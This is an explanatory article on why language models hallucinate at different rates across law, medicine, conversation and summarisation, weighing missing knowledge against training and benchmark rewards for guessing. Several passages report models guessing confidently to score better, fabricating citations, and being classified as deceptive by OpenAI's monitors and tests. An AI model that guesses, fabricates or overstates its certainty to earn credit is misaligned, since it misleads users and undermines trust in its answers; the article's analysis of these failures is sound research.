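# Hallucination rates across domains: how far missing knowledge and rewards for answering explain them

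## What a hallucination rate measures, and two explanations for the errors

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents without signalling doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of the PhD dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. It also gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. The chatbot could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

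Definitions vary between research groups, but several recent ones exclude answers that express doubt. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts a statement as a hallucination only if it has no qualifying language, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination.

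Measured hallucination rates differ widely between subjects. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta's model Llama 2 hallucinated on 88% of direct questions about randomly chosen American court cases, whereas *LLM Hallucination Statistics 2026* (Elad, 2026) reports rates below 1.5% for the best models when they summarise a text. Such differences have two possible explanations, which can both be true. One is missing knowledge, meaning that the model does not have the fact. The other is the reward for answering, meaning that training and scoring have rewarded answers more than abstentions, so the model answers whether or not it has the fact.

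### How a model comes to have facts, and to answer without them

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in passages from an enormous body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A model predicts the end of "The capital of France is" better if its weights somehow encode the answer, and by the end of pretraining they encode many facts. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge.

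The training text doesn't label statements as true or false. This hardly matters for spelling and matching brackets, because they follow regular patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no such pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will let it work out an animal's birthday from its picture. A model can learn a fact like this only if the training text contains it, and even then it may not learn a niche item, meaning a real entity or fact that appears rarely in that text.

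When a user asks for a fact the model lacks, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it produces a date or case name as fluently as it would a correct one. Random word choice can add to the errors, but it is not their underlying cause. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests at a setting where the model in theory always returns its most probable response, and the models still hallucinated on more than half of the questions.

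After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably behave as an assistant, so developers train it further with rewards. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. In another, software checks the answers, for example by comparing the solution to a mathematics problem with the known result or by running tests on a program.

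Both methods affect when a model answers as well as what it answers. Raters may prefer full, confident replies, or they may be instructed to prefer honest admissions of ignorance. Automatic checking often uses a binary reward, which gives credit for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers do not necessarily want models to guess. OpenAI's written rules for its models rank expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

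A model can also get facts from outside its weights. In retrieval, a system fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model with the question. *AI on Trial*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes legal research products that combine a language model with a database in this way. Knowledge availability means whether the model can produce the needed fact from its weights or has it in the text it is given. Reward likelihood, the corresponding term for the other explanation, is the probability that answering, rather than abstaining, earns credit.

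Two domains can differ in both missing knowledge and rewards for answering. Few people write about most federal court cases, and Dahl and colleagues found that models did better on newer cases, more prominent cases and more prominent jurisdictions, which fits the missing-knowledge explanation. But a question about a court case also often has one short answer that a scorer can mark right or wrong, while much everyday conversation has no answer key, so how readily models guess may well differ too. Outsiders can seldom check this, because developers rarely publish how they rewarded answers in each field.

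Behaviour in a domain can also change while knowledge stays the same. Norman and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 for a time added a caution to its answers about voting procedures, urging users to confirm with their local election agency. Users of GPT-4o in April 2025 no longer saw it. Under a definition of hallucination that excludes qualified statements, dropping the caution raises the hallucination rate for election questions even if the model gets as many voting dates wrong as before.

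### Errors against the world and errors against a document

Whether a statement counts as false or unsupported depends on what the evaluator compares it with. Dahl and colleagues distinguish inconsistency with the prompt, with the training text and with the facts about the world. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training text, so most measurements compare statements with the prompt or the facts. For example, a model that misstates what a court decided is inconsistent with the facts, while a model that is given the court's opinion and attributes to it an argument it does not contain is inconsistent with the prompt.

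The document sense of "hallucination" is older. Norman and colleagues trace the term to a 2017 paper on turning data into text. Early tests compared machine-written summaries with reference texts. As language models became general-purpose tools for answering questions, researchers extended the term to cover claims about the world.

The same sentence can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. Suppose a news article misdates an earthquake by a year. A summary that repeats the date is faithful to the article but factually wrong, while a summary that silently corrects it commits a document error. Dahl and colleagues point out that the same conflict arises whenever a prompt contains a falsehood, because a response that is faithful to the prompt must then contradict the facts. The standard also affects how error rates bear on the two explanations. A model summarising an article is given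 the facts it needs, so a low error rate on that task is weak evidence about what its weights contain.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model answers 50 correctly, gives confident wrong answers to 30 and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions (30/100), 37.5% of attempted questions (30/80) or 60% of questions not answered correctly (30/50). The last figure is the guessing rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

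Real models show how much the choice matters. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The same answers yield these rates:

| Denominator | Imaginary model | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
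|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted questions | 37.5% | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 60% | 33% | 99% |

Over all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini does slightly better than the imaginary model. Over attempted questions it does much worse, because it attempted only 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. Anyone who compares one study's rate per question with another's rate per attempt can rank the models in the wrong order.

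The error rate over all questions is the share of questions not answered correctly multiplied by the guessing rate. For o4-mini that is 0.76 × 0.99, or 75%; for gpt-5-thinking-mini it is 0.78 × 0.33, or 26%. The models fail to answer correctly about equally often, so nearly all of the gap comes from how often they guess. The share not answered correctly is only a rough measure of missing knowledge, because a lucky guess counts as correct and a model may get wrong something it could have got right. Different combinations of the two factors can also give the same error rate. A domain where a model misses 50 questions in 100 and guesses on 60% of them has a 30% error rate, and so does a domain where it misses 30 and guesses on all of them.

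Some evaluators calculate the hallucination rate per claim, others per sentence, response or conversation. If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with ten claims has a probability of 0.97^10, or about 0.74, of containing no errors, so about 26% of such responses contain at least one. Independence is a strong assumption. The share could be as low as 3% if every response with an error were wrong in all ten claims, or as high as 30% if no response had more than one error.

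In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. At least one hallucination appeared in 163 of the 400 conversations, or 40.8%, compared with about 53% if errors had been independent. Both answers contained a hallucination in 88 conversations. This clustering is what one would expect if conversations often stay on a subject that the model handles badly.

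The units differ more in two medical studies, one of which measures errors per sentence and the other per response. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models and found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47%. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, five systems answered 50 cancer-treatment scenarios, and between 3.3% and 10.0% of their responses contained fabricated or unsupported information. The rate for clinical notes is lower, but at 1.47% per sentence, again assuming independence, about 36% of thirty-sentence notes would contain a hallucination. The tasks also differed, since the notes had to be faithful to a source record and the recommendations had to be medically correct.

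The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 orthodontic items, 45 of which named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported by design. With so many items of this kind, the test does not estimate how often an orthodontist would encounter a hallucination in ordinary use. Allaf and Ozcan object that a single rate treats a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol as equivalent, though acting on them would lead a clinician to do very different things.

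### One list of rates, traced to its sources

Lists that rank domains by "hallucination rate" often mix all these units. For example, Elad's list in the online SQ Magazine, headed "Global LLM Hallucination Rates", gives 69–88% for law, 31.4% for real-world conversation, 15–52% for "enterprise benchmarks" and under 1.5% for summaries by top models.

The law figure goes back to Dahl and colleagues, who asked four 2023-generation models about randomly drawn federal cases and checked the answers against real-world facts. The 69–88% range probably comes from Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law*, a January 2024 summary of an early version of the study. The later paper gives 58% for ChatGPT 4 and 88% for Llama 2, a range that Elad also quotes elsewhere on the same page. Stanford HAI has also cited the study's range as 58–82%. Here too, the rate depends on the mix of questions, and the models hallucinated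 at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling.

Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers they labelled, but they counted more than false statements. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamine is, they recorded a hallucination because the answer did not address the request. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflicted with the user's input in this way and 157 conflicted with facts. Counting only conflicts with facts lowers the rate to 19.6%. The sample is also narrower than "global" suggests, since it contains only English conversations of exactly two exchanges and excludes story writing and code. Three trained annotators agreed only moderately on which answers contained a hallucination.

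The hallucination rate for summaries probably comes from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Each model summarises an article, and a second model scores the summary against the article from 0 to 1. The whole summary counts as a single hallucination if it scores below 0.5.

The "enterprise" range appears to come from AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination*, a test of 60 questions drawn from CNN news articles, many of them asking for exact figures. Elad credits another firm for the chart, so the link is uncertain, but the rates are consistent with it. All thirteen distinct rates in Elad's breakdown by model, from 15% to 52%, match a whole number of questions out of 60, after rounding. With so few questions, each one moves a model's score by 1.7 percentage points, and questions about news stories may not resemble questions about a company's own documents. The four figures cannot show whether the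 models of 2023 were worse at case law than at conversation, and worse at conversation than at summarising, because the models, the questions and the definition of an error differ between entries.

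## The theory that models are rewarded for guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent attempt to combine the two explanations. It appeared in *Nature* in April, after a preprint in September 2025. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the other, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leaves any good language model with some errors, many of them about facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear in the training text. Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. But developers compare models on benchmarks (standard tests) that mostly score an abstention no better than a mistake, so on this account models keep guessing. Theorems support the claim about pretraining. The claim about benchmarks has weaker support, from some simple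 arithmetic, a survey of ten benchmarks and an experiment with four models.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, which would be an obvious source of error. They prove that a model must still make errors if it comes close to matching the probabilities of ordinary language. The condition is needed because a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from the training text. Neither program comes close to matching those probabilities.

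The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose that every plausible text is either valid or an error, and let |V| and |E| be the number of each. Now imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary language, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. Any text with a probability above 1/|E| counts as valid and any other text as an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

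error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. Roughly, a model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from invalid ones will produce invalid ones.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. The errors together make up half of the test, in equal shares, so each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The rule wrongly accepts a false text when the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

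The argument is longer for valid texts that the rule wrongly rejects. Suppose the model gives low probabilities to texts that make up 30% of ordinary language. If the model is well calibrated, low-probability texts must also make up about 30% of its own output. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each low-probability text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The valid ones therefore account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the low-probability output consists of errors.

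The remaining correction, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output falls in the high-probability group and how often ordinary language does. Measuring it is like checking whether a weather forecaster predicts rain about as often as it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, a training algorithm able to multiply all the high probabilities by a common factor could still improve the model's predictions of the training text by doing so.

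For example, suppose someone's birthday does not appear in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the cutoff is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, falls just below it. The rule therefore correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

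### One-off facts

For a whole domain, the useful quantity is how many facts the training text states exactly once. Kalai and colleagues consider only facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, and N the number of examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

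where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 19%, but with a million they lower it to about 8%.

The bound depends on facts that appear only once in the training text because their number indicates how many facts do not appear at all. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the probability that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. For facts absent from the training text, no training method can do better than chance. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,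 uses the fact that the training text carries no information about these answers, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ended.

The error rate here is a share of all responses, with questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text. People who mostly ask about obscure relatives should therefore see more errors than the bound suggests, and people who ask about Einstein should see fewer. The result holds even when the training text contains many abstentions, because a calibrated model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as people do, and what people don't know is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

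Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly. They trained simple models, which generate each word or name based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the share of one-off facts from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a 50% error rate when every fact is a one-off is consistent with the theorem.

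Miao and Kearns also found a positive relationship in large language models that they trained further on short biographies. Its strength varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so nobody can read a domain's error rate off its share of one-off facts. In another test they left that share alone and made the models less calibrated, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, which supports the theory's claim that calibration is part of the cause. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.)

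Models also make errors that don't involve one-off facts. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, although the word was in the question. The model receives the word as tokens such as "SEE", which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

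The theory explains errors in references to books and articles less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical reference should appear many times in the training text, but models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is compatible with a lower bound on errors, because a model can make more errors than the bound. But it means that a domain can have few one-off facts and still have a high error rate.

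### Why guessing pays under binary scoring

All of this applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can and does break the link, since a model that abstains whenever it is unsure no longer matches the probabilities of ordinary text. Under the theory, the errors that remain after this training are due to how models are scored.

Under a binary reward, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will still outscore a model that abstains every time.

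A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)L on average if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better when p(1 + L) > L, which means when

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call L/(1 + L) the correctness threshold, t. It is 0 when there is no penalty, 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. For example, if p is 0.6 and L is 3, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. If L is 1, answering scores 0.2 on average, so the model should answer, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining. If t is 75% and p is still 0.6, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0.75.

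A small penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, but gets nearly three times as many questions wrong. On these rounded figures, deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put o4-mini behind.

A later run by Kalai and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because they made one model more willing to guess while keeping its weights, and therefore its parametric knowledge, the same. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. Its error rate over all questions more than tripled, while its accuracy rose slightly above that of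 o4-mini (20.2% under the same instruction).

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software fixes work; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But under its grading instructions, a response that does not help the user should get 3 or 4 points and a fair one with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so an abstention may well score less than a hallucination.

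The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence. One of the leaderboards comes from a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which do credit "I don't know", including a test of social bias where it is often the correct answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about binary grading, but it lists nine of the same ten benchmarks and so adds little independent support. It also states that language models used as graders tend to favour long responses, even when these contain errors, and often miss subtle inaccuracies. If so, they will sometimes give full credit to a confident wrong answer.

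### An experiment with stated and unstated scoring rules

Besides penalties, Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its scoring rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is encouraged and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. They call such questions "open rubric". In February 2026 they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A typical question asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

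Each model first answered normally, then used a simple check for reducing hallucinations, in which it answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
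|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score without a penalty is the accuracy, so subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 from it gives the error rate. When the rule was unstated, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject the check even though it removes between a third and two thirds of the errors.

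When the questions stated the rule, checking raised every score. Abstaining would have been pointless on questions with no penalty, so for those the researchers used a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The column therefore shows that a developer who can tell from the question which rule applies no longer has to choose one behaviour for all purposes. It doesn't show that the original check stopped lowering accuracy.

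Stating a penalty of 1 also raised scores without any check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still didn't abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

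The same data include a real case of two models reaching similar error rates in different ways. With the rule unstated and no check, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 28% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.5 to 30%. Gemini answered 71% of the questions correctly and guessed on nearly all of the rest, while Claude answered only 37% correctly and guessed on about half of the rest.

The experiment shows which methods a scoreboard favours, but not that scoreboards made the models guess, because nobody retrained a model under a different scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they give no example of a developer dropping a method because it reduced accuracy. OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite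 its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so lower accuracy does not always prevent a release.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users also seldom specify how sure they want a model to be, so questions that don't specify this are the more realistic test in that respect. Their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and don't reflect that some errors do more harm than others.

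### What the theory predicts for different domains

The theory implies that errors should be more common in domains with many one-off facts, such as details in obituaries or town meeting minutes, than in domains where the same facts recur, such as national capitals. Errors should also be more common where abstaining earns nothing. An invented example shows that the combined effect is not simply the sum of the two.

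Suppose that a model has a 95% chance of being right on some questions, a 60% chance on others and a 10% chance on the rest. In a well-covered domain, 50 questions out of 100 are of the 95% kind, 20 of the 60% kind and 30 of the 10% kind. In a poorly covered domain the numbers are 20, 20 and 60. If the model knows these probabilities and answers only when answering pays, it will make the following number of errors per 100 questions:

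| Penalty for an error | Well-covered domain | Poorly covered domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

With no penalty, the poorly covered domain has far more errors. With a penalty of 1 or 3, it has slightly fewer, because the model abstains on most of its questions. So a domain could have a low hallucination rate because the model knows a lot about it, or because the model knows little and usually abstains.

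It's hard to tell from Kalai and colleagues' evidence how much the reward for answering differs between domains. Their survey of ten benchmarks found binary scoring in nearly all of them, across mathematics, science and programming, but included none devoted to law or medicine. If guessing is rewarded almost everywhere, that could help explain why hallucination is common, but not why it is more common in some domains than others. The rewards used in training, which the survey did not cover, might differ more between domains than the scoring of public benchmarks does.

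Retrieval should help with missing facts, but OpenAI points out that it doesn't fix the scoring problem. When a search doesn't find a clear answer, a binary reward still favours guessing. Retrieved documents also don't supply everything a model needs, as the miscounted letters show.

### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the theory misidentifies the cause of hallucination. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues text. In their view, it cannot withhold an answer and has no representation of its own knowledge, because its probabilities reflect how often patterns occur in text, not whether statements are true. They conclude that the model could not identify when to abstain even if developers rewarded abstention. Their evidence is their own tests of a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that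 checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

Part of this objection is mistaken, because Kalai and colleagues do not blame scoring alone. They also hold that pretraining produces errors whatever the benchmarks reward. A transformer also needs no special mechanism for abstaining, since "I don't know" is text like any other. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model could learn to produce it as a pattern, but they doubt that it would appear in the right places.

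The SimpleQA run with GPT-5-mini is relevant to that doubt. When free to abstain, the model answered 36.8% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its original answers stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the additional questions right. The model therefore chose when to abstain at least roughly according to what it could answer.

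OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, giving the counterexample of a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates, though it is far less useful than a chatbot. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check can work, but not that one is necessary. Ackermann and Emanuilov do, however, identify an important assumption behind the threshold formula, which is that a model can accurately estimate its probability of being right. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that current models either misjudge this probability or fail to act on it.

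In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) makes a different criticism, that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but rarely cited ones, and some had no correct citation.

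The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% for models after pretraining alone and 56.7% after later training. The low figure does not mean that the earlier versions knew more, since a response without a citation cannot contain a fabricated one. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later versions than in the earlier ones. Both findings fit the idea that later training rewards answers that look well supported.

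However, Naboulsi also predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and that prediction was wrong. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they did not have. Naboulsi judges the claim that the reward causes the fabrication "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

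## Ordinary ChatGPT conversations compared with medical, legal and financial questions

Each SimpleQA question tests a single fact, but people also ask ChatGPT for explanations and advice, and those answers make several claims at once. OpenAI grades answers to prompts that resemble such conversations and has published separate results for medical, legal and financial questions. The results show that errors fell quickly from one model to the next. They are much weaker evidence on whether professional questions produce more errors than everyday ones, mainly because OpenAI selected the two kinds of question differently.

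### Errors in everyday traffic

The first detailed figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave four models access to web browsing and tested them on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It compared the older GPT-4o and o3 with their successors, gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers.

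Another language model with web access acted as the grader. It extracted factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI's hallucination rate is the share of claims with an error of either kind, and the definition makes no exception for claims that a model hedged. For whole responses, OpenAI counted only those with at least one major error. OpenAI reported these results:

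| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI also had people judge the extracted claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The remaining 25% is large compared with the error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. But the check covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it couldn't reveal claims the grader had overlooked. The ranking of the four models is probably more reliable than the exact rates, since the same grader judged them all.

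The last column matters because a model can lower its error rate by saying less. If o3's 7.7 correct claims were 87.3% of its total, it made about 8.8 claims per response, of which about 1.1 were wrong. The same calculation gives about 0.3 wrong claims for gpt-5-thinking, 0.6 for gpt-5-main and 1.0 for GPT-4o. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The faster model, gpt-5-main, had a worse trade-off, with about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones.

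Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for errors, as it does on SimpleQA. Suppose each correct claim earns one point and each wrong claim incurs a fixed penalty. With no penalty, o3 outscores gpt-5-thinking and GPT-4o outscores gpt-5-main. gpt-5-thinking overtakes o3 once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 points, but gpt-5-main overtakes GPT-4o only once it exceeds about 2.4.

Better stored knowledge probably doesn't explain why gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 on ChatGPT traffic. On SimpleQA without web access, o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking 55%, yet o3's error rate on ChatGPT traffic was nearly three times as high. SimpleQA covers only one type of question, but a large difference in stored knowledge should have shown up there. gpt-5-thinking may have made fewer errors because it browsed more effectively, which OpenAI trained the GPT-5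 models to do, or because it had become more selective about what it claimed.

OpenAI had also changed what it rewarded. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a later test with all the images removed, OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive and 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. Neither model had the information it needed, so the difference must lie in how readily they answered. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of underspecified or unanswerable questions, where gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases that called for it and o3 in 44%. Rewarding honesty may have helped most in situations similar to those used in training, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the rewards.

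### One breakdown by subject

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it used a language model to identify prompts from its traffic that belonged to five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each domain, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

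The website Aigazine reports that the model's overall hallucination rate for this traffic was 0.8% of claims. If that is right, legal and financial questions were not much worse than the rest. This comparison is fairer than most because the prompts came from the same traffic and OpenAI didn't pick the legal ones for difficulty. However, rates "below 1%" could differ twofold between domains, and a model that can search the web needs less knowledge of its own.

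The result looks very different from the hallucination rates of 58% to 88% that Dahl and colleagues found for court cases, but they tested older models on mostly obscure cases and counted errors per question. A ChatGPT response about a tenancy agreement, for example, may contain ten claims, most of them easy to get right.

Medicine was not among the five domains. OpenAI tested health separately with HealthBench, which has 5,000 example conversations, each with its own marking criteria. HealthBench scores performance and safety but does not give a hallucination rate. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adjusts the scores for length, deducting 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the main version of the test. Without such an adjustment, a developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to prefer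 models that say more, and each additional claim could be wrong.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare over time. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking had major errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, in the same comparison that included GPT-5.2. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for what appears to be the same model. The claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half, which a change in the model alone is unlikely to produce. Unless Aigazine misread the chart, OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays reporting by Mashable, gives GPT-5 Thinking an average hallucination rate of 16.8%, apparently without browsing.

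The GPT-5.2 card reports that OpenAI used automated monitors to check GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning in large samples of pre-release traffic and found the model deceptive 1.6% of the time. Deception here includes fabricating facts or citations and sounding surer in the answer than in the reasoning. By Aigazine's figures, 5.8% of the model's responses contained a major error, so even if every deceptive response contained one, they would make up less than a third of the responses with major errors. In the rest, the monitors presumably found no sign that the model doubted what it wrote. This fits missing knowledge, but rewards for answering could also explain these errors, because a model trained to guess may not write down its doubts first.

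A prompt's instructions can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise abstain. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", which ruled out the reply "I can't see an image".

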